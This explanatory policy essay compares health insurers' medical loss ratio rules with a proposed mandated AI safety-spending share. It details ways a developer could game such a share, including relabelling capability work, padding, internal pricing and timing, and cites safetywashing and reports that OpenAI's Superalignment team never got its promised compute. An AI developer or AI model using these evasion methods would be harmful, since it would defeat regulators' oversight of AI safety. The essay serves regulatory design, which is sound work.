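The Break Up Big Medicine Act, a Senate bill from Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Josh Hawley, would prevent self-payment by separating the companies. According to BenefitsPRO, it would bar a company from owning both a medical provider and an insurer, a pharmacy benefit manager, or a drug or device wholesaler. Existing companies would have a year to comply, and federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties could sue those that didn't.

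But the bill doesn't appear to stop an insurer from owning a pharmacy benefit manager. UnitedHealth would have to separate its insurer from its clinics but might be able to keep Optum Rx, which receives more money from the group than the clinics do. The senators' 2024 bill focused on separating benefit managers from insurers and pharmacies, but it never left committee.

If ownership were banned, contracts could replace some of it. Most of Optum's doctors are not its employees, so the ban's effect would depend on which other arrangements it covered.

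Separating the companies would also remove integrated insurers' incentive to prevent unnecessary hospital treatment. Insurers argue that integration may be the best way to manage technology, privacy, quality and cost, according to BenefitsPRO. Smith (2026), in *Break Up the Real Medical Cartel*, accepts that these companies have conflicts of interest but argues that the bill misdiagnoses the problem and could make care less affordable.

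The bill was still a proposal when Smith wrote in November 2026. Arkansas has passed a narrower law that bars benefit managers from owning pharmacies, and opponents have challenged it in court.

### Raising the threshold

The *Care Over Profits Act of 2026* (H.R. 7861) would raise the minimum share of premiums that insurers must spend on care in the individual and small-group markets from 80 to 85 percent. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026, and PolicyRisk's tracker for the bill showed no further progress by late August. The higher minimum would apply to plan years starting from January 2026, for which insurers had already set their prices.

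The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2283* (2026), which had its first reading in February, is stricter. It would set a minimum medical loss ratio of 90 percent from 2028 and let the state's insurance commissioner demand details of insurers' payments to related businesses when they file their prices.

A higher threshold affects the workarounds differently. The table shows the effect on the hypothetical insurer with its original $74 million of spending on claims and quality improvement.

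| Threshold | Rebate owed | Left for administration and profit | Extra margin allowed per extra $1 of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2m | $19m | 25 cents |
| 85% | $6.7m | $14.3m | 18 cents |
| 90% | $11.5m | $9.5m | 11 cents |

The last column shows that a higher threshold weakens the incentive to raise claims and premiums together. But an insurer can still avoid a dollar of rebate by relabelling a dollar of overhead or overpaying a sister clinic by a dollar, and at a 90 percent threshold it has almost six times as much rebate to avoid. More insurers would also fall below the threshold, where they have little reason to control claims. AIR argues that raising the Medicare Advantage minimum would probably not reduce waste at integrated companies, because it would give them more reason to record extra diagnoses and provide overpriced or unnecessary care.

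AIR also describes a limit in dollars instead of a percentage. A Medicare plan that receives $1,200 a month for an average patient can keep 15 percent, or $180, for administration and profit. If it records enough illnesses to raise the payment to $1,440, it can keep $216. A fixed limit of $180 would remove that gain and stop insurers from earning a larger margin by letting claims rise. But insurers still couldn't keep savings beyond the $180, and their parent companies could still take profits through clinics they own.

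Massachusetts already requires a medical loss ratio of 88 percent for individual and small-employer policies. Its health insurers owed $51.6 million in rebates in 2024 and $75.6 million in 2025, according to GBH's *Insurance rebates coming soon for 350,000 people in Massachusetts* (2025). In 2026 they owed only $6.1 million. The totals don't show whether insurers complied by charging less or by letting claims rise.

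The state also regulates premiums directly. In July 2026 it negotiated smaller increases with seven insurers and rejected another insurer's increase. It expects these decisions to save customers more than $72 million, far more than that year's rebates.

### Pressure to lower it

In February 2026, CMS asked whether it should adjust the 80 percent standard in some states to keep their individual markets stable. Its 2019 payment rule had simplified the process for requesting an adjustment, but no state had applied since, according to the law firm Groom (2026). CMS therefore also asked how to encourage applications.

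The final rule, issued on 15 May, did not change the standard. Groom's *CMS Issues 2027 HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters Final Rule* (2026) reports that CMS will consider the comments in future rulemaking. The official entry, CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027* (2026), lists amendments to parts 150, 155 and 156 of the federal regulations but none to part 158, which contains the loss-ratio rules.

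### Dental insurance in Massachusetts

The federal ratio does not apply to dental policies, but states have begun to set their own rules. Massachusetts voters approved an 83 percent minimum ratio for dental insurance in 2022, and in August 2026 the state ordered six insurers to pay $8.4 million in rebates. Massachusetts was the first state to enforce such rebates, according to its Division of Insurance's *Healey-Driscoll Administration Returns $14.5 Million to Health and Dental Insurance Consumers* (2026). Thirteen other states have passed dental loss-ratio laws.

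The sum is only about 0.8 percent of the $1.06 billion that the state's dental insurers earned in 2025. They spent an average of 85.2 percent on care, according to the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Dental Insurance Annual Comprehensive Financial Statement Reports*, so the industry as a whole was already above the minimum.

The effect on dentists' prices may matter more. Tufts cSPA (2022), a policy centre at Tufts University, predicted before the vote that insurers might comply by letting dentists charge more. Kamyar Nasseh and Marko Vujicic, researchers at the American Dental Association, later compared claims in Massachusetts with those in five other north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states. ADA News' *Massachusetts orders $8.4 million in dental insurance rebates* reports that the prices insurers allowed for dental procedures rose 5.2 percent relative to the other states after the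 vote. By early 2025 the gap was 7.4 percent. Insurers seem to have started raising these allowed prices in the second half of 2023, before the minimum loss ratio applied.

This is more direct evidence of cost padding than the main studies of health insurers offer, because the study measured prices and not just total claims. But it didn't measure premiums, and it had no data on individual insurers, so it can't show whether those below 83 percent were the ones paying more. Something else in Massachusetts could also have pushed prices up. The researchers' employer had campaigned for the rule and represents the dentists who receive the higher payments, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a finding that critics could use against the rule.

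Those critics include the think tank American Action Forum, whose *Not Smiling* (2024) says one insurer left the small-business dental market before the rule began, reportedly because it expected to raise premiums by 38 percent.

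## How could an AI developer game a mandated safety share in the same ways?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They didn't say how to calculate the third. No government appears to have turned the appeal into a rule, so we can only infer how a developer would respond to one, mostly from what insurers did.

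### The one-third proposal and its successors

The paper's list of qualifying research is broad. It includes making models honest and reliable, understanding how they work internally, testing them for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, and building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The paper describes a one-third safety share as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That is true only if another third goes to something else, and a law would have to define that other category.

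In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a more detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*. It would regulate computing power ("compute") instead of money. For example, a developer would have to use at least 25 percent of its compute for safety research and publish the code and results. At least 70 percent would have to serve outside customers, which leaves no more than 5 percent for capability research. Safety research would get at least five times as much compute as capability research. If developers instead had to spend one-third of their research money on safety, safety research could get half as much money as capability research.

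The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once auditors learned to enforce it. Developers could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

Existing laws take a different approach. California's 2025 frontier AI law makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. One federal bill would require developers to report serious safety failures and security breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Another would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

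In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised in a White House accord to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety work, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how developers could pay for that work.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. According to Gan, the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

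Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the following month, before selling shares to the public. In a passage Gan quotes, the company says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A safety share would require it to account for compute by workload, which it doesn't normally do.

Even the total for research is hard to establish. Gan reads the filing as showing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more includes research and model development, but also service for free users and the company's own use of its models.

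### A $10 billion example

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on safety and $9 billion on capabilities. (For scale, R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.) The law requires a safety share of one third, calculated as

**Safety share = safety spending ÷ (safety spending + capability spending)**

The developer's share is 10 percent. Each of the responses in the table would raise the reported share to one third.

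| Response | Reported safety | Reported capability | Actual safety | Actual capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1bn | $9bn | $1bn | $9bn |
| Adds $3.5bn of safety work | $4.5bn | $9bn | $4.5bn | $9bn |
| Moves $2.33bn from capability to safety | $3.33bn | $6.67bn | $3.33bn | $6.67bn |
| Relabels $2.33bn of capability work | $3.33bn | $6.67bn | $1bn | $9bn |
| Cuts capability spending to $2bn | $1bn | $2bn | $1bn | $2bn |
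| Moves $7bn of capability work outside the rule | $1bn | $2bn | $1bn | $9bn |

A regulator who saw only the reported totals couldn't tell whether a developer had moved $2.33 billion into safety or just relabelled that amount as safety spending. The regulator also couldn't tell whether the developer had cut its capability work or sent it elsewhere.

The rule also doesn't limit capability spending in dollars. Once the developer reaches the one-third minimum, each extra dollar of safety spending allows it to spend two more on capabilities. With a minimum of 25 percent, each one would allow three more, and with a minimum of 5 percent, nineteen more. An insurer at the 80 percent threshold can keep only 25 cents more for overhead and profit for each extra dollar it spends on claims.

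A developer could also comply honestly without slowing its capability work. Gan's model starts with a developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If the developer moved 20 points from customers to safety, safety would have 25 percent, a third of research compute, and capability research would still have 50. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would prevent this.

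### Relabelling capability work as safety

Insurers reported overhead as quality improvement, but all the spending they reported in that category came to less than 1 percent of premiums. The AI developer in the example would have to relabel 26 percent of its capability budget. This may be easier than it sounds, because much AI work has more than one purpose.

| Activity | Why it might count as safety | What else the developer gets |
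|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | The model does fewer things its users didn't intend | A more useful product |
| Securing the company's computers | Dangerous models are harder to steal | Protection for trade secrets |
| Moderating content | Fewer people can misuse the model | Fewer complaints and lawsuits |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The company learns about risks before release | Information on what to improve |
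| Building tools that find software flaws | Defenders can fix the flaws first | Something to sell |

A developer would do most of this work without a safety rule. If all of it counted, the developer might reach the one-third share by reclassifying existing work, as WellPoint planned to do with its nurse hotline and wellness programmes.

Shared costs would also be a problem, as insurers' rent and executive salaries were. An AI developer could count part of a model's training cost as safety spending because its safety researchers study the model. If training cost $3 billion and safety researchers ran a tenth of the experiments on the finished model, the developer might claim $300 million, even though it would have trained the model anyway.

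A regulator might ask for evidence that the work had made models safer, much as insurers must be able to show measurable results from their quality programmes. But some of the usual measures of safety improve whenever a model becomes more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, and they tested how easily safety benchmarks allow this.

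They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, calculated from 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reasoning. Then they checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also did best on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean both measures ranked the models in the same order. They regarded any correlation under 40 percent as low.

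For MT-Bench, in which AI judges grade a model's answers in conversation, the correlation was 79 percent. For Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models, it was 62 percent. Researchers had used both to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. By comparison, the average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability tests was 67.5 percent. (The comparison is a little unfair to the alignment benchmarks, because a score combined from 12 tests is less noisy than a single test and so tends to correlate better with everything.)

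A developer could therefore train a larger model, get higher alignment scores, and report the cost as successful safety work. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, though not all, correlate highly with general capabilities, and they say it is difficult to predict which ones will. A high correlation doesn't show that work aimed at a benchmark is worthless, since either that work or greater capability could raise the score, and a low correlation doesn't show that the benchmark measures anything useful. The models they tested are also now old. The study is better evidence that a regulator couldn't rely on such scores than that developers have misused them.

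Genuine safety research can also advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would help capability research as much as giving it another 5 percent. Gan's simulations suggest that regulators need to know whether safety research has this effect. A regulator that didn't know how productive safety research would be could still choose a fixed share that kept catastrophe risk within 0.3 percentage points of the risk under the best share. Not knowing whether the research also advanced capabilities could leave the risk 5.9 points higher in Gan's main case, because a regulator that knew could have demanded more safety work. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, so the difference between them matters more than their size.

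The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, so it proposes that developers publish the research they do with their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors, which should discourage it from relabelling its most valuable capability research as safety. But the group would let developers withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and rivals may learn little from what is published. Developers might also keep their latest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant.

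### Padding the safety budget

Some developers might actually spend the required money on safety work, but choose work that achieves very little. Their incentive to do this would depend on how much they want to spend on capabilities.

If the minimum safety share is k, each dollar of capability spending requires k ÷ (1 − k) dollars of safety spending. When k is one third, that is 50 cents. For a developer that sees no benefit in the safety work, the rule works like a 50 percent tax on capability spending. The developer will pay the tax as long as another dollar of capability work is worth more than $1.50 to it, and it will look for whatever work qualifies as safety with the least effort.

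Large computing runs would be an obvious way to inflate safety spending. A company may need years to hire and train hundreds of good safety researchers, but it can repeat the same safety test on every intermediate version of a model almost immediately. An auditor would struggle to object, because some safety research does need a great deal of compute, as does using one AI model to monitor another.

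When chips are scarce, however, padding the safety share with pointless tests takes compute away from serving customers and training the next model. According to Gan, Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its supply. A rule that counted dollars rather than compute would let the developer pad its budget with other things, such as consultants or conferences.

The penalty would also affect the incentive to pad. Suppose the developer had to pay any shortfall into a public safety fund, as insurers pay rebates. It would owe $3.5 billion if it did nothing, and spending that amount on padding would cost it no more. The AI Futures Project's option of donating compute to nonprofits gives a developer a better use for resources it can't use well itself, provided that it doesn't control the nonprofits.

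Publication does much less to prevent padding than relabelling. Rivals can't gain from useless results, so the developer loses nothing by publishing them.

### Paying a parent company or investor for compute

UnitedHealthcare can buy care from clinics that its parent owns. The closest AI counterpart is Google DeepMind, whose parent company builds its own chips and runs its own data centres. A developer in this position that buys all its safety compute from its parent for $1 billion could agree to pay $4.5 billion for the same compute. Its safety share would rise to one third, but the group would have spent nothing extra.

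But raising the price of all compute wouldn't increase the safety share. If capability research also cost 4.5 times as much, the developer would report $4.5 billion in safety spending and $40.5 billion in capability spending, and its safety share would still be 10 percent. An insurer doesn't have this problem, because its clinic's prices affect claims but not premiums. The AI developer would have to pay more for safety compute than for capability compute, and an auditor could compare the two prices without knowing what an outside supplier would charge.

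A developer could plausibly excuse a smaller difference. Cloud companies charge less for large, long-term contracts than for occasional use, so a developer could put its capability research on a long-term contract and pay the full rate for its safety experiments. If the full rate were twice the contract rate, the developer would report $2 billion in safety spending instead of $1 billion, and the share would rise from 10 to 18 percent.

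A rule that counted chips or hours of use instead of dollars would make prices irrelevant. But unless it adjusted for speed, it would count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, so a developer could meet its share with old chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that an OpenAI safety team received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

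Developers without a parent company often buy compute from their investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises reported accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major shareholder. Anthropic buys compute from Google and Amazon, which have both invested in it. Its registration statement says that "strategic business partners" hold most of one class of its shares.

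Overpaying an investor is less attractive than overpaying a sister company, because the developer's other shareholders bear part of the loss. The developer and the investor could avoid this loss by shifting prices within a single contract. If the developer spent its whole $10 billion budget on compute from one investor, the investor could charge $2.33 billion more for the safety part and $2.33 billion less for the rest. The total bill would stay the same, but the safety share would rise to one third. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, and none has yet had a reason to.

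### Timing and estimates

Insurers can raise their ratio for a year by overestimating the medical bills they haven't yet received. AI developers could exploit timing in other ways, and OpenAI's best-known safety promise shows how much the wording matters.

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed its allocations every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

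One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year without breaking the promise. OpenAI later described the commitment as one to AI safety generally, which would let it count compute used by other teams.

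The timing of the compute matters because researchers can apply what they learn early to every later model. In Gan's assumed scenario, a constant safety share paid for by customers lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the safety work in the early stages lowers the risk to about 51 percent at the same total cost to customers. A developer that put off most of its safety work until the last year of a four-year period would do the reverse.

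The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount of compute while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, 20 percent of what it had in July 2023 would have been 2.5 percent of its total three years later. A law could create the same problem if it used the previous year's budget as the denominator. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, according to Gan. A company whose whole research budget grew that fast could meet a one-third minimum based on last year's budget by spending about 8 percent of this year's on safety.

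Long contracts leave further room for estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If reserved compute counted towards the share at signing, a developer could earmark some of it for safety and later use it for something else. Short measurement periods would also be risky, because a developer that knew which week the regulator would examine could run its largest safety experiments then.

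The OpenAI pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty, so it can't show how a company would respond to a legal requirement. But it suggests that a law would have to specify the denominator, the period and the activities that count.

### Would the minimum become a target?

There is little good evidence that insurers with high ratios cut back towards the threshold. For AI, the risk of such cuts depends on where the minimum is set. Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent is far below one third, so a one-third rule would be unlikely to lead the company to reduce its safety share. A 5 percent rule might suggest that it was already doing enough.

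The AI Futures Project's first step, a 5 percent minimum, applies to all compute, while Anthropic's 6 percent applies only to research compute. Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute must be lower than 6 percent, and it could be above or below the minimum. Developers might also disagree about whether to count security or moderation as safety, so whether a company meets the minimum could depend on the definition used.

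A company's safety share can also fall without the company cutting its safety work. A developer that spent $4 billion on safety and $6 billion on capabilities would have a share of 40 percent. It could increase capability spending to $8 billion, lowering its share to one-third, and still comply.

### Moving capability work outside the denominator

An AI developer could try to shrink its denominator, which would be its own spending, by having some of the work done elsewhere. An insurer's denominator is harder to shrink because it consists mostly of premiums that customers have paid, which are hard to hide.

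Modern models learn partly from text and solved problems that other models produce. The AI Futures Project describes how a developer could exploit this by selling access to its model to an outside company, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. Under the group's proposal, this would count as serving a customer and help the developer reach the 70 percent minimum. A developer could also train new models on records of how customers used the old ones. The group would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, and would have auditors check that customers were genuine. It also warns that developers might generate data before a restriction took effect.

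Other methods seem possible, though these are guesses about how companies would respond. A developer could license technology from a sister company in a country without the rule. It could let a start-up do the research, then buy the start-up and record the cost as an acquisition. It could also record its engineers' use of AI models to build the next model as an ordinary office expense.

Moving $7 billion of work this way would be conspicuous, but the developer could combine several smaller steps. Suppose it classifies $2 billion of its engineers' AI use as office costs, pays an outside company $2 billion for training data that the rule doesn't count, and relabels $1 billion of the remaining capability work as safety. It now reports $2 billion of safety spending and $4 billion of capability spending, so safety is exactly one third of the reported total. It actually still spends $1 billion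 on safety and $9 billion on capabilities.

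## Where does the comparison between insurers and AI developers fail?

The comparison fails most clearly on relabelling. Health insurers relabelled little spending to meet the rule, but AI developers could relabel a great deal to meet a safety share. The insurance record may also look worse than it should as a precedent, because the rise in claims disappointed the rule's supporters, while supporters of a safety share want a similar rise in safety spending.

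### Most insurance spending comes with a bill

The hypothetical insurer counted $73 million of claims and $1 million of quality improvement. Each claim has a patient, a date, and a treatment, and an examiner can check it against the doctor's or hospital's own record of the bill. The quality improvement figure depends much more on the insurer's account of what its staff did, but it is so small that even a large exaggeration would barely change the ratio.

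To measure an AI developer's safety spending, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own account for nearly all of it. If a researcher runs an experiment that makes a model both safer and more useful, nobody outside the company has a record of why the researcher ran it.

The same rate of exaggeration would therefore distort an AI developer's ratio far more. Exaggerating quality improvement expenses by 41.5 percent, the midpoint of what federal examiners found, would add only 0.3 points to the hypothetical insurer's ratio. A developer that exaggerated its whole safety budget at that rate could spend $2.36 billion of a $10 billion research budget on safety and report $3.33 billion. It would appear to meet a one-third minimum while falling almost 10 points short. Developers may not exaggerate at the same rate as insurers. They would have more to gain from it, but auditors would also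 look harder at a category that determined whether a company complied.

Invoices wouldn't help much, because a developer's largest bill is for computing capacity that any of its teams can use. Even the cost of safety's share depends on how the developer divides that bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments that quarter, at a significantly higher price than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. That was about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, according to Sacra's investor-research profile, *Anthropic*.

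Suppose short-term compute costs 50 percent more per unit than the rest and makes up half the compute bill, and safety teams use 6 percent of all compute. For the same amount of work, safety is 5 percent of the bill if the accountants assign those teams the cheaper compute and 7.5 percent if they assign them the more expensive compute.

So we can't assume that AI developers would relabel as little spending as insurers did. A law could make relabelling harder by counting only spending that someone outside the company can confirm, such as fees to independent testers or compute donated to outside researchers. But that would exclude most in-house safety research, which may be more valuable because outsiders often can't study a developer's unreleased models.

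### A safety share leaves profit alone

The medical loss ratio limits an insurer's profit margin, but a safety share doesn't depend on profit because it divides safety research spending by all research spending. A developer with a $10 billion research budget has the same safety share whether it makes or loses $5 billion.

The argument that companies would pad their costs to increase their profits is weaker for AI developers than for insurers. Higher claims may let an insurer collect higher premiums, but a developer that wastes an extra dollar on safety can't charge its customers more as a result. The waste helps the developer only if the developer wants to do more capability research than its current safety budget allows.

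The rule would still discourage developers from cutting the cost of safety work. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on safety and $10 billion on capabilities, exactly meeting a one-third minimum, and then finds a way to run the same safety tests for $1 billion less. Its safety share falls to 28.6 percent. To comply, it must spend the $1 billion on other safety work or cut capability research by $2 billion, so it can't simply keep the saving. The insurer whose nurses prevented unnecessary treatment faced the same problem, which was a serious flaw in a rule meant to make insurance cheaper. In AI, the effect may be harmless or even helpful, provided that the developer has other useful safety work to fund.

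Leaving profit out also avoids the problem that AI developers' profits are erratic. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, partly because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. A limit on profit would have no effect on an unprofitable company such as OpenAI, whose costs in 2025 were about 2.6 times its revenue.

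### Higher claims could count as a success

The insurers that had to change did so mostly by paying more in claims. That was largely a failure for Congress, which wanted lower premiums. But Bengio and colleagues proposed a safety share to make companies spend more on safety, and for that purpose the insurance result is encouraging, because companies below a legal minimum did spend more in the required category within three years.

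The required change was much smaller for insurers, though. An insurer that spent 71 percent of premiums on claims had to raise its spending on claims by about 13 percent to reach 80 percent at the same premium. The developer that spends $1 billion on safety and $9 billion on capabilities would have to raise its safety spending by 350 percent to reach one third without cutting capability research. The insurance data don't show how companies respond when they have to make an increase that large.

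Insurers could also raise their spending on claims just by bargaining less hard with hospitals, whereas a developer that needs to spend more on safety has to find people and projects. It could reassign computing capacity faster than it could hire, since much of that capacity is already under contract. According to Sacra, Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly all of its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. Moving some of that compute to safety wouldn't require new money, but it would leave less for customers or capability research.

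The optimistic reading also depends on how hard insurance claims are to fake. Cicala and colleagues could conclude that most of the increase was real because administrative costs changed too little for relabelling to explain it. If a developer's safety share rose from 10 to 33 percent, an economist couldn't draw the same conclusion from its accounts, because capability research is large enough that relabelling some of it as safety could explain the whole increase.

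Even if a mandate did increase spending on safety, it would not necessarily make AI safer. Insurers' extra spending on claims may have gone entirely to higher prices for the same care. Similarly, if a law made every developer double its safety payroll at once, and the number of qualified people stayed the same, developers could end up paying the same people twice as much. Higher pay should eventually attract more people, but it would do little in the first year or two.

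This objection is a strong reason not to treat the safety share as a measure of safety, but a weaker one against the mandate itself, because some of the extra money would probably buy useful work. If the developer added $3.5 billion of safety spending and wasted half of it, it would still have $2.75 billion of useful work, compared with $1 billion before. We can't tell from the insurance evidence what fraction a developer would waste, and that fraction matters more than whether spending shifts to safety.

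### What accounts do AI developers publish?

Insurers had been filing standard accounts with state regulators for years before the medical loss ratio rule, so economists could measure its effects. AI developers have only begun to publish accounts, and those accounts don't report research spending in a common format.

Anthropic now discloses more about its finances than any other independent American developer. It added unaudited third-quarter results to its prospectus in November 2026 and then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As Sacra points out, its expense line for compute and infrastructure, $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, covers more than serving customers. The line is therefore neither a research budget nor a cost of sales.

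OpenAI filed for a share listing on 8 June 2026 (PitchBook, 2026), but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, not through a regulator, as Cape Fear Advisors notes. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing beyond 2026, saying that the company wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026). The new date is the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026). Google DeepMind's spending is included in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet.

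The research group Epoch AI has divided three developers' spending into research compute, compute for serving customers, staff and everything else. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that sold shares to the public in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Source of the figures | Total spending | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Press reports | $9.7bn | 42% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Listing documents | $314m | 45% |
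| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Listing documents | $312m | 59% |

The two Chinese companies' documents show that a developer can report its research compute separately, which would supply part of the denominator for a safety share. But Epoch AI's breakdown has no category for safety, and Anthropic's own estimate covers a single week, whereas the insurance study had five years of ratios from before the rule.

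### Who would claim a shortfall?

An insurer that misses the threshold owes each customer a definite sum. An AI developer that underspends on safety may endanger people who have never bought anything from it, and there is no obvious way to calculate what it owes each of them.

If an AI developer fell short of its required safety share, refunding its customers would make little sense. Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers supply 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue and some 40 million smaller ones supply the rest. If a developer with the same mix refunded a $3.5 billion shortfall in proportion to what customers paid, $2.6 billion would go to large customers. The refund would give them a discount on AI without making anyone safer. The Medicare Advantage rule is a better model because an insurer that falls short pays the government.

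Shareholders are unlikely to complain either, since they would often gain from lower safety spending. Anthropic is a partial exception. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. But that duty doesn't commit the company to spending any particular amount on safety.

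An AI safety share would have no claimant, but a regulator could still check developers' spending without waiting for a complaint. Insurance customers rarely know their insurer's ratio, and federal examiners found the $3.6 million that Tufts still owed. Without claimants, though, the regulator would lose some outside pressure, such as the City of Columbus lawsuit that ended the flat allowance for quality improvement.

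### A handful of companies

Cicala and colleagues estimated that claims in the individual market rose 7 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Their data included 179 insurers in that market in 2010. The margin of error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, so with six AI developers that varied as much as the insurers did, the same estimate would have a margin of about 33 points either way.

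A safety share might have a much larger effect. A budget increase from $1 billion to $4.5 billion would be obvious without statistics, but it would be harder to tell whether the law had caused it. The insurance study compared companies below the threshold with companies already above it. If the minimum safety share were one third, every large developer might start below it, leaving none to compare against. Growth would also make most comparisons over time unreliable. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, according to Rijo, so its safety budget could have grown several times over without any law.

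The small number of AI developers does make auditing easier. Regulators do not fully examine most insurers in a given year, but a regulator overseeing six developers could examine all of them annually and keep staff in each company.

### Technology groups that own both laboratories and data centres

Most large integrated insurers took shape after the medical loss ratio rule, but some AI groups already own both a laboratory and the data centres it uses. Google supplies computing power to its own laboratory and, according to Sacra, has a contract to supply Anthropic with at least $121.3 billion worth. SpaceX develops language models that compete with Anthropic's and sells Anthropic access to its supercomputers for $1.25 billion a month, SiliconANGLE reports.

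These groups would gain less from high internal prices than integrated insurers do, because a safety share wouldn't limit profit at either the laboratory or the data centre. They would benefit only if safety compute were priced higher than capability compute.

AI developers' internal payments could be harder to see than insurers'. Insurers and clinics in the same group bill each other, and listed groups usually report the totals. UnitedHealth's 2025 accounts show $168 billion going to Optum from the rest of the group, according to Brookings. An AI laboratory and a data centre within one company may never bill each other, so an auditor would have only the company's own account of how it splits costs between them.

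Internal payments are already hard to trace at a few health companies. Humana includes its pharmacy benefit manager in its insurance segment, so payments between the two cancel out. Kaiser Permanente isn't a listed company, so the Brookings researchers had to reconstruct its internal payments from tax forms and an audit. Their first total for its outside income was $6.8 billion below the audited figure.

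Regulators could compare the price a company charges its own laboratory for compute with the price it charges outsiders. If SpaceX charged its own laboratory far more for safety compute than it charges Anthropic, the difference would be hard to justify. The comparison would work only for similar contracts, since a commitment lasting until 2029 should cost less per hour than capacity rented for a month.

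Those sales also mean that a safety share could send money to a developer's competitors. If Anthropic bought more compute for safety research, some of the payment could go to Google or SpaceX, which could spend the profit on their own models. Rival insurers are in a similar position when they pay Optum's doctors, but the safety share would be meant to slow or balance capability research, and this money could help fund that research.
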